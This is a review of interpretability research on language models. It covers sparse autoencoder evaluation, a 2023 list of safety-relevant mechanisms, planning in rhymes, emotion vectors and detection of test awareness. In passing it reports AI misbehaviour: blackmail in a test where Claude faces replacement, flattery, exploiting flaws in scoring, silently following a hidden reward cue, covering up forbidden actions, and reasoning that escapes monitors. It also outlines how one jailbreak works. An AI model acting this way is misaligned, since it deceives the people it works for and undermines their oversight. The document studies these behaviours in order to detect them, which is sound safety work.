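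That advantage depends on knowing the right directions. When the SAE had to learn them, matching pursuit gave the best reconstructions but matched the true features poorly. Squeezing the same features into fewer dimensions improved its reconstructions but made the matches worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded that it was fitting the accidental overlaps between directions. This supports the 2023 preference for simple encoders, though for a somewhat different reason. Bricken and colleagues had feared that a stronger encoder would find features the model could not use, whereas here the stronger encoder missed true features.

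Simple encoders were far from perfect too. The best SAE detected features with an average F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Linear classifiers trained with the right answers reached 0.97, so a single linear step could detect most of what the SAEs missed. Part of the gap may come from the size of the dictionaries, which had only 4,096 entries. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because real models probably have more features than any dictionary has entries. When a dictionary is too small, training favors merging features that occur together. Stronger correlations between features accordingly improved reconstruction but slightly reduced F1, much as Henighan and Olah had feared.

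Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reported a much larger failure. They generated data from 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When features varied widely in frequency, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

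The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features, which helps reconcile these figures. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the top 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so an SAE can rebuild much of the data while missing most of the true features. This is still a serious problem for anyone looking for a rare feature.

Interference between features is also high in this test. With 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, it is typically about √(20/100) ≈ 0.45 on each read-out, nearly half the strength of a feature. But interference cannot be the whole explanation, because TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common. In that same case, another type, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200 despite explaining about 67% of the variance. TopK again did best in a further test on correlated features from SynthSAEBench.

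For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions that they had partly fixed at random values. These are their results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google:

| | Fully trained | Directions kept near random start | Directions fixed at random | Encoder weights fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
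| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The near-random version also came close on interpretability, scoring 0.88 against 0.90. But each of its directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, which allows a similarity of 0.6 with almost any target, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The near-random SAE could therefore learn a great deal about the true features, if there are any.

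The versions with fully random parts are a cleaner comparison, and they did clearly worse at editing facts. But fixed random directions came within 0.03 of a trained SAE at detecting concepts. For almost any concept, a dictionary with more than 70,000 entries will contain some that match it by chance. Korznikov and colleagues presented their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of the method.

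Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six of the standard measures. Two score the effect of removing selected features, and these scores could get worse as an SAE trained for longer. One of the two ranked a dictionary with perfect features below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Measuring how well a few features detect concepts was more reliable. The most reliable version used 113 datasets, but it also distinguished poorly between similar SAEs. Chanin could not check the interpretability score or the fact-editing test against known features, because both need real language.

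Another way to check whether dictionary learning finds true features is to compare separately trained dictionaries. Conjecture's researchers reasoned in 2022 that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so true features should turn up repeatedly. Chanin cites a 2025 result by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained on the same model from different random starts share only about 30% of their features.

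## The list of safety-relevant things to look for inside models

In the longest note of Anthropic's July update, Olah and Jermyn asked which features would matter most for safety. Other researchers had mostly proposed looking for lying and deception, but Olah and Jermyn thought there were many more good targets. They divided these targets into mechanisms that might exist inside language models and behaviours that models already showed but nobody could explain.

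### Mechanisms that might exist

Olah and Jermyn used "feature" broadly, to cover properties of the input, intermediate pieces of knowledge, and actions, which they compared to motor neurons. Researchers had already found neurons near the end of a model that complete a word made of several tokens. Models might also have features for high-level actions, which set off behaviour lasting many tokens. These would be of little safety interest alone, but Olah and Jermyn expected them to be closely connected with other items on the list, such as planning.

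On planning, the July 2023 Circuits Update asks how a model coordinates a sequence of actions, whether it represents what those actions will lead to, and whether it has goals or runs some kind of search. The update does not treat coordination alone as very worrying, but reasoning about how to achieve an outcome is central to many safety questions, because a model that can do it might also work out that deceiving someone would help.

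Social reasoning covers what a model represents about its user, especially the user's mental and emotional state. A model needs some of this to reply helpfully. The worrying version is social planning, in which the model uses its understanding of how its words affect people to push them towards a particular state of mind.

A model also learns to imitate many characters, or personas, from its training text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards responses that people rate highly, is meant to keep the model to one of them, the assistant. Olah and Jermyn wanted to know what makes a model switch personas, because whatever does so might also undo that training. They also asked whether the assistant has something like emotions or beliefs that change during a conversation, and whether any behaviour bypasses personas.

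The last mechanism was situational awareness, meaning whether a model knows that it is a model, how its developers trained it, and that they can modify it or turn it off. A model that understood its training could behave well during training to score well, and that behaviour would then be poor evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

### Behaviours that need explaining

Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to do harmful things despite its safety training. Olah and Jermyn asked why they work and whether interpretability could reveal new ones before an attacker finds them. They also grouped caginess in response to adversarial tests, sycophancy and self-preservation under "instrumental reasoning". All three could serve some further goal, but they could also have much more benign causes. A model might flatter users, for example, only because human raters had rewarded agreement. The behaviour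 looks the same either way, so the researchers hoped to distinguish the causes by examining the mechanism.

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from its prompt without changing its weights. Olah and Jermyn worried that this could allow "inner optimizers", learned processes that pursue their own objectives. They wanted to know which circuits carry out in-context learning and what assumptions are built into them. Their final question was why RLHF works when it does. RLHF might bring out abilities and personalities that the model already has, or it might build new circuits. It might also delete much or little of what was there. Whether RLHF is a viable safety method depends on the answer.

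### From a feature to a safety test

Ten months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found features that may correspond to several items on this list. They trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. Some of the features concerned deception, sycophancy and power-seeking, and amplifying such features could change the model's behaviour in corresponding ways. But the team warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

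A model needs some representation of lying to follow the plot of a novel, so a feature's activity on text about lies shows only that it correlates with the concept. If amplifying the feature makes the model lie, the feature can cause lying, at least when researchers push it to unusual values. Neither result shows how often the feature is active when the model lies unprompted or when it is honest. To build a reliable monitor, researchers need to know both rates, including in situations they did not foresee.

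### Planning a rhyme

The best evidence on actions and planning comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues' 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a substitute for the model's neuron layers out of 30 million learned features and traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt. Because the substitute is imperfect, they treated each tracing as a hypothesis and tested it by changing features in the original model.

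The model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas and separate features that promote naming a capital. Suppressing the "name a capital" features made the model give answers that were not capitals. Suppressing the Dallas features made it name other states' capitals, and replacing the Texas features with California features produced "Sacramento". The "name a capital" features represent fairly abstract actions, though each concerns only what to say next.

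Writing a rhyme requires looking further ahead. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line. When they suppressed both features at the line break and activated a feature for "green" taken from another poem, the probability of the final word changed. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect.

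The researchers found planned words in about half the poems they examined. The method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so these examples show that planning occurs, but not how common it is. One of the researchers gave a smaller example in the forum discussion *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. To answer a question with "An astronomer", a model must settle on "astronomer" before it can choose "An" over "A", so training on next-word prediction rewards a little planning.

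Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the rhyme experiment on the larger Claude Opus 4.6 with a different tool. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, V, turns an activation vector *h* into a written description, and the second, R, turns the description back into a vector. Training minimizes the average of

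|*h* − R(V(*h*))|²

so a description earns a good score if the second copy can rebuild the activations from it. The finished autoencoders accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote it to be about a mouse, ran both versions through R, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. "Mouse" and "house" then became the most common rhymes, but the intervention worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines. The researchers acknowledged that it might have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely.

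Both studies show a model choosing a word several tokens in advance and writing towards it, which is part of what Olah and Jermyn meant by planning. This behavior does not involve predicting what a reader will do or choosing words to cause a result outside the text.

### Emotions and the assistant persona

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the assistant has something like emotions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They then removed directions that also varied in emotionally neutral text. This gave them one vector per emotion without needing an SAE.

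The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol, the "terrified" vector was more active for a dose of 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg in otherwise identical prompts. This is also relevant to social reasoning, because the model was representing the danger of the situation rather than the user's stated mood. In another test, vector activity at the start of the assistant's turn predicted the emotional tone of its reply (a correlation of 0.87) better than activity at the end of the user's message (0.59).

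All of that evidence is correlational, so Sofroniew and colleagues also tested for causation. They had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, as in chess rankings. The more strongly an activity activated the "blissful" vector, the higher it tended to score, with a correlation of 0.71. The researchers then added the vector to the model's activations while it read half of the activities. Those activities' scores rose by 212 points on average, which on the usual Elo scale is enough to raise the chance of being chosen from 50% to about 77%. Adding "hostile" lowered scores by 303 points. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that correlated most strongly with preference also had the largest effects when added.

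The same vectors influenced how often the model resorted to blackmail, flattered users or exploited flaws in how its work was scored. Sofroniew and colleagues call the patterns "functional emotions" and stress that these patterns do not imply subjective experience.

Olah and Jermyn had also asked whether such states change over a conversation. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting state that could change. The vectors mostly represented the emotion relevant to the current phrase, regardless of whose it was. The team then trained a classifier to detect a speaker's underlying emotion even when the speaker hid it. It picked the right one of 15 emotions 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% by chance. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the test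 dialogues. A model may still track the assistant's emotions by attending to earlier tokens when needed.

### Knowing about the test

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned that it might be in a test. But the autoencoder's descriptions of its activations referred to a "constructed scenario". If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in actual use.

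Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that ought to affect that suspicion. They compared tests with real use, steered the model's awareness of being evaluated, and rewrote test scenarios to be more realistic. Their measure of suspicion changed as expected each time, even in transcripts where the model almost never voiced it.

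A transcript counted as "aware" if an automated grader flagged the description of any one of 50 tokens sampled from it. The grader agreed with human judgements 97% of the time. If the other 3% were all independent false alarms, it would flag 78% of transcripts containing no awareness, because each transcript gives it 50 chances to make a mistake. It flagged only two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. False alarms must therefore occur on far fewer than 3% of descriptions, at least on this kind of text.

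The descriptions are less dependable, and often make false claims about the text the model is reading, such as that it mentions a historical source when it doesn't. Broad themes are more accurate than details, and claims that recur at several tokens are more likely to be true. But the researchers could check only claims about the text, not the claims about the model's reasoning that a safety monitor has to rely on.

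The researchers had causal evidence in one simple case. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the description of one token in those instructions, changing "reward" to "penalty", and added the resulting difference to the activations. This made the model give odd numbers more often than a random change did. Because the edit did not name odd numbers as the answer, this result is harder to dismiss than that of the mouse experiment.

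### Separating sinister causes from benign ones

Interpretability has also begun to clarify ambiguous behaviour, as Olah and Jermyn hoped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, which looks like deceit about the tool's output. But it had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and when it answered, it attended more strongly to that result than to the tool's. Descriptions mentioning deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the conflict but had not planned to deceive.

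An early version of the same model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The idea that the user was really a Russian speaker kept recurring in the descriptions. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. They also tested the method on a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned for an earlier study, so the cause was already known. Automated investigators found the cause more often with the autoencoder than without. This is closer to a test of practical reliability than the individual cases are, though researchers had planted the flaw.

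Lindsey and colleagues traced how one jailbreak worked. Broadly, the model began to answer before it had identified the request as harmful, and then its tendency to finish a grammatical sentence delayed its refusal. This single case doesn't establish how many other jailbreaks work the same way.

### The priorities of December 2026

On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing networks into interpretable parts. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

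One of Lindsey's reasons was that models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason was that, in a series of incidents, AI systems had attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody had to find out why. Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text as a basis for production monitors, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

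Much of the 2023 list remains among the new priorities. They include finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, which was the purpose of the list's second half, and monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words, which continues the interest in deception and situational awareness. The team also still studies how training shapes a model's character. It now gives less priority to the complete inventory of features that was meant to make the search systematic.

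Several of the original items still lack a mechanistic explanation. Induction heads explain how a model continues a repeated pattern, but not how it learns an unfamiliar task from a few examples. The emotion vectors do not explain what makes a model leave the assistant persona, and the rhyme studies do not show whether a model has goals that last beyond a single reply. This work also has not found a mechanism for social planning or determined how much of what RLHF brings out was already in the model.
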